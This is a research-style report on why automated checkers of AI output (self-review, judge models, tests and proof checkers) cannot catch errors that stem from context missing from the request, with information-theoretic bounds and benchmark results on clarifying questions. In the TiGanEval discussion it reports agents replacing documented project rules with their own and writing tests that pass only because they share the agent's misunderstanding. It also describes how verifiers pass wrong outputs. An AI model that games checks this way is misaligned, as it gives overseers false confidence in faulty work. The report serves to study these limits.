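# Errors in AI output that automated checking cannot resolve without outside context

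## How AI output is checked automatically, and what a checker can see

Language models now write more text and code than people have time to read, so other software does much of the checking. This software may be a second language model, a set of tests, a tool that looks up facts, or a program that verifies mathematical proofs. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025 OpenAI's automatic code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. Such checks remove many errors, but some errors get past all of them, however capable the software, because it has no access to the facts that would expose them.

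Suppose a user asks a question about phones, and the model gives a clear, correct answer about mobile phones, but the user meant landlines. Nobody who reads only the question and the answer could tell that the answer is wrong for this user, because another user might have typed the same words and meant mobile phones.

The example comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech on why models produce plausible falsehoods. The paper divides plausible responses to a prompt into valid ones and errors, and uses that division to derive a lower limit on how often a model will err after its first stage of training. It discusses the phone case under the heading "Latent context" but leaves it out of the theory, because its definition of an error depends only on the prompt and the response. It suggests that the theory could be extended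 to include "hidden context", information that is absent from the prompt but determines whether the response is an error, and connects this with aleatoric uncertainty (roughly, uncertainty that more training data would not remove). The later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), keeps the same kind of definition, so the limits in both papers do not count the landline mistake.

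In this report, the *generator* is the model that produces an output. A *checker* is any automated system that accepts, rejects or criticises that output; other names in the literature are critic, judge and verifier. The checker's *evidence* is everything it can use to assess the output: the request, the output itself, any files and tools it can access, and what it learned in training. *Missing context* is a fact that determines whether the output is right but is not in the evidence, such as the one missing word in the phone case.

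### The kinds of checker

The simplest automatic check is self-review, in which a model receives its own output, usually along with the request, and returns a list of faults or a revised version. It judges the output using the same reading of the request and the same knowledge that produced it. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes several versions. In Self-Refine, one model writes, criticises and rewrites until it meets a stopping rule. In Chain-of-Verification, the model writes small factual questions about its draft and answers them before giving a final response. Across the arithmetic, commonsense, planning and code tasks in the survey, self-correction with no outside signal gave mixed and often negative results, while correction with outside help beat the baseline in every case listed. Some of that help was generous, such as an oracle stopping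 rule, which tells the model when its answer is right.

Besides rereading their work, agents (models that act on a computer over many steps) can run the program they have just written, open the files it produced and query the system. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sorts the outcomes of such checks into three kinds: the check exposes an error, exposes none, or yields nothing usable, for instance because it timed out. But the agent chooses the checks, so an agent that has misread its instructions is likely to test for the wrong thing.

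A second model can review the output, but much depends on what the designer gives it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) sets out the options. The generator can review its own output in the same session, with access to the whole conversation, or in a fresh session, with either the request and the output or the output alone. A different model can review with either of those last two sets of inputs. A reviewer without the request has to judge the output on its intrinsic merits, so it may approve a good answer about mobile phones when the request was about something else.

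Models that grade answers use one of three formats, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates with sample prompts. The judge may read one response and score it, say from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. It may read two responses and pick the better one or declare a tie. Or it may rate a response against a reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) defines this third format as a function that takes the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, and returns a verdict of correct or incorrect. If the reference was written by someone who knew what the user wanted, it gives the judge the missing context. A reference answer about landlines, for example, would expose the mistake. Such references seldom exist outside benchmarks, because a user who already had the answer would not need to ask the model.

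The clearest evidence that a checker's inputs matter comes from code review. Trębacz and colleagues first gave GPT-5 only the proposed change, and it found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. When they gave the same model the whole repository and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Special training then improved the results further. They also point out that a checker used during training can draw on extra information about the task, so it need not guess what the developer intended. A reviewer in daily use often has to work with "incomplete specifications and evolving conventions", and the repository contains only what the team has written down.

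Fact-checking tools search for their own evidence. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) describes three stages: a model splits a complex claim into smaller claims that it can check, searches for relevant material, and uses both to give one verdict on the original claim, with a justification. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), the checker receives a scientific claim and the five best-matching sentences from a search, must use nothing else, and answers "Support", "Contradict" or "Not Enough Evidence". *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles that a model wrote from memory, includes a hard rule in its prompt that a claim is never refuted just because the evidence does not mention it; without the rule, a naive judge marks such claims as false. A checker that can return "insufficient"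 can report a gap in its evidence, but it would not do so for the phone answer, where every claim about mobile phones is true and the search would confirm it.

A test runs a program on a set of inputs and passes if the results match the expected ones. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real software problems, counts a model's repair as successful if it passes the unit tests.

A proof checker takes a formal statement of what must hold, together with a proof, and accepts the proof only if every step follows. For software, an accepted proof shows that the code meets the statement on every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody chose. *Intent Formalization* (2026) similarly distinguishes tests and simple contracts, which can be checked by running the code, from logical contracts, which need a program verifier. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes code that passes verification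 as mathematically guaranteed to satisfy its specification. No other checker offers as strong a guarantee, but it covers only what the formal statement specifies.

### Meeting a specification and having the right one

A *specification* is a statement of what the output must do, written in prose, tests or formal logic. A checker can test an output against its specification perfectly even if nobody has found out whether the specification describes what people wanted.

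*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program meant to sort a list, with a specification that requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. A proof checker correctly accepts the program, because the specification omits the condition that the output must contain the same items as the input.

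Anyone who reads "sort a list" knows that the items should still be there afterwards, so a further checker that receives both the original request and the formal specification has a chance of detecting the discrepancy that the proof checker missed. Amster and colleagues built a tool that does this. In the phone case, by contrast, the request is itself the incomplete specification, and a checker has no fuller statement to compare it with because the missing details are only in the user's head.

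### Counting a checker's mistakes

A checker can make two kinds of error. A *false accept* is a wrong output that it passes, and a *false reject* is a right output that it rejects. For example, a generator might produce 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. If the checker rejects 80 of the wrong outputs and 45 of the 900 right ones, it makes 20 false accepts and 45 false rejects.

| | Passed | Refused | Total |
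|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

The user receives 875 outputs, and 20 of them are wrong. The *residual error rate*, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, is 20 / 875, or 2.3%. Without the checker, it would have been 10%. The checker also rejects 45 good outputs, which are more than a third of its rejections.

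The residual rate depends on the generator as well as the checker. Write *p* for the share of outputs that are wrong, *a* for the share of wrong outputs that the checker passes, and *r* for the share of right outputs that it refuses. Then

residual error rate = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)).

In the example, *p* is 0.1, *a* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.05. If the same checker worked on a generator that was wrong half the time, it would pass 100 wrong outputs and 475 right ones, and the residual error rate would rise to 17%. A similar effect appeared in the ten agents that Luo and colleagues studied. Their self-checks detected 61% of wrong solutions and passed 90% of right ones, but only 52% of the solutions that passed were correct. The formula gives this result if about two thirds of the first attempts were wrong, although that is a rough estimate because the published figures are averages across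 agents.

Published rates also use different denominators. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a checker on an agent's retail tasks refused 83 of 137 wrong results and 16 of 92 right ones. It therefore accepted 54 wrong results and 76 right ones, a residual error rate of 42%. The paper's headline figure is a false-pass rate of 21%, because it divides by all 229 attempts and doesn't count six of the accepted wrong results, in which the agent never said it had finished. Both figures are correct, but someone deciding whether to rely on an accepted result needs the 42%.

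A checker can make false accepts and false rejects at different rates. When models reviewed their own answers to questions about medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that the odds of a mistaken verdict were 56 times higher if the answer was wrong than if it was right. Those checkers erred mainly by accepting wrong answers. Other checkers reject too much. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested executable checkers written by models and found that 88–96% of each model's false rejects came from checkers that rejected every case in their task, which avoids false accepts but makes a checker useless. Designers can also shift the balance on purpose. Trębacz and colleagues chose to miss somewhat more bugs to reduce false alarms, reasoning that developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many.

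### The error floor

Some of the 20 wrong outputs that got through may be slips, such as a wrong total or a misread file, that a better checker would catch from the same evidence. Others may be like the answer about mobile phones, where the evidence fits a right answer just as well as a wrong one. A better checker could reject these only by also rejecting right answers that look identical to them.

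The *error floor* is the error rate that remains however good the checker becomes, as long as its evidence stays the same. The next section proves that such a floor exists. The *reliability ceiling* is 100% minus the error floor, so if at least 1% of accepted outputs must be wrong, at most 99% can be right.

A *blind spot* is a kind of error that a checker, or a whole family of checkers, always or nearly always passes, whatever the cause. It is easy to confuse with a floor. Missing context and poor training both create blind spots, but when the cause is poor training, a better checker would catch more of the errors with the same evidence. When the evidence is insufficient, the remaining options are to supply more of it or to use *escalation*, which means having a person decide the case instead of the system.

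Missing context has three main sources. The first is unstated requirements, where the user had a purpose or condition in mind but did not mention it, as in the landline example. The second is domain knowledge, where the output breaks a rule of the trade or organisation that practitioners know but the checker has no record of. The third is preferences, where two people with the same request and the same facts would want different outputs, so the checker would need information about the particular user's taste.

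## Why a checker cannot recover information it was never given

*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) gives an example of a request with two readings. A user types "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget" into a tool that turns questions into database queries. The budget may apply to both genres, or only to the thrillers, in which case the user wants every horror film regardless of budget.

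Suppose that 70% of the people who write this request want the budget limit on both genres and 30% want it only on thrillers. The generator writes a query that limits both. A checker with only the request, the database and the query must accept or reject that query. Accepting is wrong for 30% of users, and rejecting is wrong for 70%. Choosing at random does not help, because a checker that accepts with probability *q* errs at a rate of 0.3*q* + 0.7(1 − *q*), which is never below 0.3.

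The 30% is a rate across everyone who sends this request. Each sender meant one thing and could say which, but their requests look identical.

A stricter checker doesn't make the accepted outputs more accurate, either. If it rejects the outputs for half of these queries, it can't tell which users meant thrillers only, so 30% of the accepted half will still be wrong. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a theoretical paper on building reliable systems from unreliable parts, expresses this in odds. Passing a check multiplies the odds that an output is right by the rate at which the checker accepts right outputs divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Here the two rates are equal, so the odds stay at 7 to 3.

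In general, a checker that cannot tell several possibilities apart has an error rate of at least one minus the probability of the most likely one. Xu and Yu (2026), in *Probe Before You Preach*, prove this for tutoring software that must work out why a pupil made a mistake. A pupil who answers −4 to (−2)² may have squared the 2 and put the minus sign in front, multiplied −2 by 2, or slipped despite knowing the rule. If the probabilities of these explanations were 40%, 40% and 20%, a program that saw only the answer would misdiagnose at least 60% of such pupils. It would achieve that minimum by always choosing either of the two most likely explanations.

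### The same limit in bits

Information theory gives the same number by a longer route, which is worth following because it also covers cases where nobody knows the exact odds. It measures uncertainty as *entropy*, written *H*. For the film request,

*H* = −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits.

Two equally likely readings would give 1 bit, and a request with only one possible reading would give 0.

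Fano's inequality, which Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s, connects this uncertainty to the error rate. In the form that *Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory* (2018) uses, if somebody can guess which of *M* possibilities is true with an error rate of *ε*, the remaining uncertainty is at most

*h*(*ε*) + *ε* log₂(*M* − 1),

where *h*(*ε*) is the binary entropy, meaning the entropy of an event that happens with probability *ε*. With two readings, *M* − 1 is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the last term disappears. The binary entropy of the error rate must therefore be at least 0.88 bits. It reaches that value at *ε* = 0.3 and doesn't drop below it again until *ε* passes 0.7, so the error rate is at least 30%.

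With more than two possibilities, Fano's inequality can give a lower bound slightly below the true minimum error rate. For three readings with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, the entropy is 1.16 bits and the bound is about 29%, while the true minimum is 30%.

The other half of the argument is the *data processing inequality*, which says that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about something else. Write *U* for what the user meant, *E* for the checker's evidence and *V* for the verdict, or for anything else that the checker computes. The *mutual information* *I*(*U*; *E*) is the number of bits by which seeing *E* reduces uncertainty about *U*. If the checker computes *V* from *E*, perhaps with the help of random numbers unconnected with the user, then

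*I*(*U*; *V*) ≤ *I*(*U*; *E*).

The checker produces its verdict, *V*, using only the evidence and some random numbers. Each possible verdict is as likely for one user as for another who supplies identical evidence, even if they meant different things, so the verdict provides no way to distinguish them.

Intermediate steps cannot add the missing information either. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but Xu and Yu show that this chain adds no information about the hidden cause if the model wrote it from the same inputs. A larger model is also only a different way of computing *V* from *E*. Aksu proves that no series of checkers working from the same evidence can beat the best single decision from that evidence, even if the checkers share no blind spots.

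### What computation and training do add

Computation can still be useful. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code. By the standard measure, the messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, even if nobody can read them. The paper proposes a measure that counts only the information an observer with limited computing power can use. Decrypting the messages increases that quantity, which the paper describes as invalidating the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) uses the same measure but says that processing makes existing information easier to use without creating any, so the inequality still holds. The second description seems clearer, because the inequality is not about ease of use.

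*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. The paper discusses AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at games from their rules alone, without human examples. By the standard measure, AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because everything it found out already followed from the rules. Errors that a better checker would catch, such as a wrong total, are similar, because the evidence already implies that they are wrong.

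The film query is different because the evidence doesn't determine what the user meant. More computation gives better access to the information in the inputs, as *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues, but changing that information takes a new observation. The 70% sets the limit only if it is the probability a careful reader would assign given *all* the evidence. If the user's previous message complained about expensive thrillers, a careful reader would shift towards the thrillers-only reading, while a weak checker might overlook the message and stay at 70/30.

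Training can supply those odds. A language model learns by predicting text, and its training loss measures how little probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Majumdar (2026) shows in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that this loss cannot fall below the uncertainty about the output that remains once the request is known. Under his assumptions, the loss approaches that limit as the model and its training data grow. A model at the limit would have learned that 70% of people mean both genres, but it would have no other information about the person asking.

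Accurate odds still reduce errors. A checker that wrongly treated "thrillers only" as the more common meaning would reject the query and be wrong 70% of the time, compared with 30% if it used the correct odds. The error rate also depends on how a model uses the odds. A generator that picked readings at random in the proportions 70 to 30 would be wrong for 42% of users (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), compared with 30% if it always picked the likelier one. Kalai and colleagues argue that the first stage of training pushes a model towards probabilities that match real frequencies. They reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the match was good after that stage and worse after reinforcement learning. A finished product's probabilities may therefore be less accurate than the raw model's.

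### Majumdar's reliability ceiling

Majumdar's paper builds this reasoning into a general theory of how reliable a model can be at a task. He describes a task with three random variables: the request *X*, the target output *Y*, and the latent context *C*, which is everything relevant to *Y* that is absent from *X*. For the film request, *Y* is the query the user wanted and *C* is whether the limit covers both genres. He defines the reliability ceiling as

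*R*\* = *I*(*X*; *Y*) / *H*(*Y*),

the fraction of the uncertainty about the target that the request removes. It is 1 if the request fully determines the target and 0 if the request reveals nothing about it.

Majumdar's main theorem follows from the data processing inequality. A model turns the request into an internal representation and then into an output, and each step can lose information about the target *Y* but cannot add any. The output therefore never carries more than a fraction *R*\* of the information in *Y*. This bound does not depend on the model's size or design. Majumdar states the theorem for generators, but it also applies to a checker that sees the request and the output, because the generator made the output from the request alone.

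He then divides the missing context into a resolvable part, *C*ᵣ, which exists somewhere and could in principle reach the model, and an unresolvable part, *C*ᵤ, which he describes as subjective information with no fixed value. The gap below perfect reliability divides accordingly:

1 − *R*\* = *I*(*C*ᵣ; *Y* | *X*) / *H*(*Y*) + *I*(*C*ᵤ; *Y* | *X*, *C*ᵣ) / *H*(*Y*).

The bar means "given", so the first term is what somebody who already had the request would learn from the resolvable context. The two terms account for the whole gap because he assumes that the request and the full context together determine the output. This gives him three types of task.

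| Type of task | What is missing from the request | Highest possible ceiling | Majumdar's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully verifiable | Nothing | 1 | Formal proofs, arithmetic, code with a complete specification |
| Ideally verifiable | Only context that somebody could supply | 1, once the model has that context | Factual questions, code with an ambiguous specification, medical diagnosis |
| Unverifiable | Some context with no fixed value | Below 1 | Creative writing, open-ended advice |

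A second theorem applies when a designer adds context, for instance by letting the model search documents or putting examples in the prompt. The added context raises the ceiling if it contains any new information about the target, but never by more than the resolvable part of the gap.

In the film request example, suppose the checker also receives the user's search history, and that the history points to the right reading for 90% of users, whichever reading they meant. Out of 100 users, 70 meant both genres and 30 meant thrillers only, so the history points to the wrong reading for about 7 of the first group and 3 of the second. The lowest possible error rate falls from 30% to 10%. The remaining uncertainty falls from 0.88 to 0.43 bits, whereas one more word in the request would have removed it entirely.

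### Where the theory is weaker

*R*\* is the share of the information in *Y* that *X* carries, not a success rate, although the name "reliability ceiling" suggests one. If the tool only ever received the film request, *X* would never vary and so would carry no information about *Y*. The ceiling would be zero, yet a generator that always limited both genres would satisfy 70% of users. If the tool instead received 1,024 different requests, all equally common and each with its own pair of answers split 70 to 30, knowing the request would supply 10 of the 10.88 bits of information in *Y*. The ceiling would then be 92%, but the lowest possible error rate would be 30%, the same as with the single request.

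The ceiling can also rise without changing the error rate. If the search history pointed to the right reading for only six users in ten, it would still carry some information, and the ceiling in the one-request case would rise from 0 to about 3%. But even among users whose history suggested thrillers only, those who meant both genres would outnumber the others by 28 to 18. The best verdict would therefore be the same for every user, and it would still be wrong 30% of the time. It is safer to calculate an error floor directly, by finding the share of cases that the best verdict gets wrong for each body of evidence and then averaging those shares.

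Another difficulty is that a request can have many acceptable outputs. Two programs may differ in every variable name and both be correct, and a person who asks for a poem about rain might be happy with any of a thousand poems. Uncertainty about which of the acceptable outputs is the target *Y* lowers *R*\*, even though any of them would do. Majumdar is aware of this and suggests that for code the ceiling should treat all programs that pass the same tests as one output. He also derives a lower bound on the probability of failure that allows for up to *N* target answers within tolerance of a single output:

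probability of failure ≥ (*H*(*Y*) − log 2*N*) / (*L* log |𝒱|) − *R*\*,

where *L* is the length of the output in tokens (words or pieces of words) and |𝒱| is the size of the model's vocabulary, so that *L* log |𝒱| is the most information the output could hold. This answers the objection in principle, but the bound is often too weak to be useful. In the example with 1,024 requests, there are 2,048 possible answers, which take at least 11 bits to write down. With *N* = 1, the formula gives 9.88/11 − 0.92, which is slightly below zero, and a failure rate of at least zero is no news. The true minimum is 30%.

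His more useful result here is that a checker that sees only the request and the output cannot be right every time if the request alone does not determine which outputs are acceptable. The problem arises when the set of acceptable outputs changes from one user to the next and the evidence does not show which set applies. Having many acceptable outputs is harmless in itself, since a checker can accept all of them.

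The unresolvable context is the most awkward part of the theory, because mutual information is only defined for variables with a probability distribution, and it is hard to see what distribution to give something that "has no fixed value". In the proof about verifiers, Majumdar deals with this by fixing one evaluator and treating that person's taste as the value. That works mathematically, but one could ask that person about their taste, and Majumdar himself lists a user's style preferences as resolvable. If a person has no view about which of two poems is better, no fact is missing, and it is unclear that choosing either poem is an error. The theorem on added context doesn't settle the matter, because it assumes that the added context reveals nothing about the unresolvable part, and so assumes that this part of the gap is permanent.

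Majumdar offers some evidence from public benchmarks. On most writing benchmarks the best scores were well below the maximum, and on all but one of them the leading models scored close together, as they would if they had reached a ceiling. On the mathematics benchmarks where models scored close together, their scores were nearly perfect. This fits the theory, but models with similar training might have similar scores well short of any ceiling, and he acknowledges that nobody can observe the ceiling directly.

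### Ways round a forced verdict

The 30% limit applies when the output serves only one reading and the checker must accept or reject it on the evidence it has. Changing either condition can remove the limit.

One option is to return an answer for each reading. Saparina and Lapata train a model to return a short list of interpretations, each with its own answer. For the film request, it would return two labeled queries, one that limits both genres and another that limits only thrillers. Every user finds the right query in the list, so a checker can accept it without error. This is consistent with the list version of Fano's inequality, given in *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012). With a list of two, the error rate can be zero even when oneful bit of uncertainty remains, and this case has only 0.88 bits.

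Someone still has to choose from the list of interpretations. A person can do so at a glance, but a program that expects a single table of films cannot, and an agent cannot send a payment to both of the people a user might have meant. Saparina and Lapata limit their lists to five interpretations and suggest that a clarifying question may suit requests with more.

A checker can get past this limit by asking a question, because the reply adds evidence from the one person who knows. But the expected answer has to differ between the competing readings. Xu and Yu illustrate this with the pupil who wrote −4. Asking for (−3)² separates all the modelled possibilities, because a pupil who applies the rule correctly gets 9, one who misplaces the minus sign gets −9, and one who multiplies gets −6. Asking for (−2)³ would be a poor choice, because the correct rule and the misplaced sign both give −8.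 The next section looks at the evidence on whether language models ask good questions, or ask at all.

The remaining option is to give no answer. Kalai and colleagues use it to reject the common view that language models inevitably state falsehoods. They describe a system that answers using a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. This system never errs, so a lower bound on errors applies only to systems that have to answer.

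How often a system should abstain depends on how much harm a mistake does. Kalai and colleagues propose telling a model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*. A right answer scores one point, "I don't know" scores zero, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With a threshold of 50%, the penalty is 1, and answering the film request scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3, the average is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, and the model does better to abstain. Aksu gives an equivalent rule, under which abstaining on this request makes sense if it does less than 30% as much harm as a wrong answer.

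Kalai and colleagues also report how two OpenAI models from 2025 did on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. One of them, o4-mini, almost never abstained and got 75% of the questions wrong and 24% right. The other, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52%, got 26% wrong and got 22% right, so abstaining removed many errors and lost few right answers. But more than half of the answers it gave were still wrong, so it often answered when it should have abstained. SimpleQA questions also have definite answers. When a request is ambiguous, a model must identify the other reading before it can register uncertainty, and abstaining loses more right answers. If a model abstains on the film request, then of every 1,000 people who send it, 300 avoid a wrong query and 700 lose a right one.

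A system that abstains will often escalate the case to a person. But the argument also applies to people, so a human reviewer who sees only the request and the query faces the same 30%. Escalation helps if the person is the user, knows what the user wanted, or can ask.

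## Ambiguous and incomplete requirements

The person who asked for horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget knew whether the budget applied to both genres and could have made that clear with one more word. Other faulty requests are harder to fix because the user doesn't have the missing fact either, or believes something false. The type of fault in a request determines who could supply the fact, and therefore whether a checker could ever obtain it.

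When a request can be read in several ways, the user knows which reading they meant. They can explain it if asked, and sometimes they have already made it clear in an earlier message or in an example attached to the request.

A request may also leave out something the user knows. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a database question about "quick pit stops" that doesn't define "quick". Any number of seconds would fit the wording, so the intended cutoff can't be guessed, but the user or a colleague knows it and would give it if asked.

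Asking the user helps less when the request omits something the user does not know. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, describe an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner tells an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The agent does so, and the shop starts charging customers twice. The request logs show that when a payment timed out, the charge had usually gone through and only the response was lost. The owner has not read the logs, so does not know that a retry is dangerous, but anyone with access to the project's records could find this out.

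Finally, a request can be mistaken. In another of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the owner proposes splitting database commands at every comma, although some of the quoted values contain commas. An agent that checks the project can find both the mistake and the fix. Only the user can resolve some other mistakes. Trinh and colleagues include a request for statistics about northern California schools that names schools in southern California. Any careful reader can see the contradiction but can't tell which part of the request to drop.

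### Context that the request lacks but the project contains

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark, TiGanEval, out of tasks like the payment one. It has 40 tasks in software engineering and 24 in research, such as machine learning experiments. Each task has five requirements, fixed in advance, that a program can check. The opening instruction comes from an owner who understands only part of the job, and it covers none of the requirements in 39% of tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%. The agent can work out the rest from the project's code and records or by running experiments. Human reviewers checked that this evidence pointed to a single required behaviour. For comparison, the same agents also worked from an instruction that stated all five requirements.

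An agent given the partial instruction may submit its work up to four times. After a failed submission, another model plays the owner and describes one bad consequence the owner would notice in use, such as a double charge, without stating the rule the work broke. The table gives the share of tasks in which eight leading models met all five requirements.

| Model | Full instruction, one submission | Partial instruction, first submission | Partial instruction, after four submissions |
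|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64% | 11% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 69% | 5% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 61% | 3% | 23% |
| Kimi-K3 | 75% | 22% | 59% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81% | 28% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81% | 25% | 61% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78% | 11% | 31% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 83% | 19% | 45% |

On the first submission, every model scored 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with the full one. This measure is strict, since work that meets four requirements out of five counts as a failure. When requirements are counted individually, the drop is 23 to 43 points, which is still large. The models could mostly do the work when they had the full instruction, so their trouble with the partial one was in finding out what the work was.

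The models failed partly because of how they treated the instruction. When they were told to take the owner's words as the complete specification, the share of requirements they met on the first submission was 16 to 34 points lower than when they were told to take those words as evidence. Liu and colleagues also tried a separate planning phase with three of the models, but it did not raise the success rate of any of them.

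Feedback helped, but after four submissions the models still scored 16 to 47 points below what they achieved in a single attempt with the full instruction. Of the problems the owner reported, agents across the eight models fixed 45% by the next submission and another 15% by the one after, leaving 40% unfixed. In 84% of those unfixed cases, the same model had met the requirement when the full instruction stated it. The owner reports a symptom, and the agent has to work out the rule behind it. In one task, the owner complains that a response ended without the program returning its connection to a shared pool. The rule is that the program must close the response exactly once, whether it finishes, fails or is abandoned halfway. Some agents fixed only the case in the complaint, then wrote a test that passed because it reflected the same misunderstanding and covered only that case.

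Liu and colleagues also audited 100 failed attempts, this time from all twelve models they tested, including four small ones. In 72 of them the agent had mishandled evidence:

- In 25, it replaced a rule that the project documents with one of its own.
- In 21, it ran a replay of past events that printed the violation, and then never fixed it.
- In 11, it repaired the reported case and missed the rule.
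- In 10, it followed the owner's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it.
- In 5, it never ran the experiment that would have decided the matter.

Of the rest, 24 were breakdowns, such as an agent repeating the same call, and 4 were repairs that broke something that had worked. The 21 cases with a printed violation are the most striking, because a separate checker reading the same output could have caught them.

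With the partial instruction, the eight leading models reached 56–81% of their full-instruction score on software tasks but only 30–66% on research tasks. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to how noticeable violations are. A program that breaks an unstated requirement tends to misbehave when run, but an experiment with the wrong control or range of values still runs normally, so the agent has to learn the requirement by reading the records.

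TiGanEval cannot measure how often real projects contain the missing fact, because its designers made sure that every task contained it. Liu and colleagues provide separate evidence from 100 real sessions between users and coding agents. In 56% of the sessions, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Human annotators judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later. The paper's summary describes these as inferable "from the project", but the annotators counted anything in the session up to that point, including error messages, so some of the information was not available when the agent began. The annotators also knew how each session continued, which may have made some requirements look more obvious than they were.

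Even allowing for that, much of the context missing from a request can still be obtained. In the double-charge example, even a highly capable checker has no basis for rejecting a working retry module if it receives only the owner's request and the new code. If the designer also gives the checker the request logs, the error is no longer part of the floor, and whether the checker catches it depends on the checker's ability. Somebody would have had to ask the user about the other half of the added requirements.

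### Do models ask?

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much it helps models to ask clarifying questions. They took 500 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, whose descriptions human annotators had judged complete enough to work from, and had GPT-4o write a shorter version of each that left out details such as error messages. Six models then attempted the problems in three settings: with the full description, with the short version and no way to ask questions, and with the short version and a simulated user who had the full description and knew which files needed changing.

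Asking the simulated user questions raised the success rate by up to 74% relative to working from the short description alone. With the user's help, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full description. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. But the prompt in this experiment required the models to ask questions, which they hardly ever did otherwise.

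In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues randomly gave each model either the full or the short description and let it decide whether to ask questions. An ideal model would ask about every short description and none of the full ones. The table shows how often each model asked within its first three turns when the prompt merely permitted questions, and then when the prompt described them as critical to success.

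| Model | Permitted: full description | Permitted: short description | Critical: full description | Critical: short description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 56% | 3% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 19% | 36% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 3% | 6% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30% | 69% | 4% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 43% | 93% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When encouraged more strongly to ask questions, Llama asked about nearly everything, whether or not anything was missing, and DeepSeek-V2 almost stopped asking. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although its coding ability was close to Claude Sonnet 4's. Only Claude Sonnet 4 with the stronger prompt came close to asking when information was missing and not otherwise. The short descriptions were also obvious from their length, so this was an easy version of the problem.

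These models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones still vary widely in how often they ask for missing information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports 100 sessions per model on office tasks with incomplete requirements, in which the model had a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

Trinh and colleagues made the gaps harder to spot. Each of their 300 database and software tasks contains three to five gaps, which can be missing values, ambiguous phrases or contradictions, and an agent must resolve all of them to pass. With every gap filled in advance and three attempts allowed, four models from early 2026 solved 75–89% of the tasks, but they solved only 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and its questions covered 61% of the gaps in the database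 tasks but only 35% in the software tasks. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 23% and 27%. Trinh and colleagues suspect that models guess more on software tasks because they have learned so much about common practice, and a guess based on common practice looks reasonable even when it is wrong for the project.

In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the newest models on 100 tasks based on real jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Each job had paid at least $4,000. The agent first interviews a simulated client who knows the complete requirements, then builds the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra passed all the tests on 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 on 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 on 60%.

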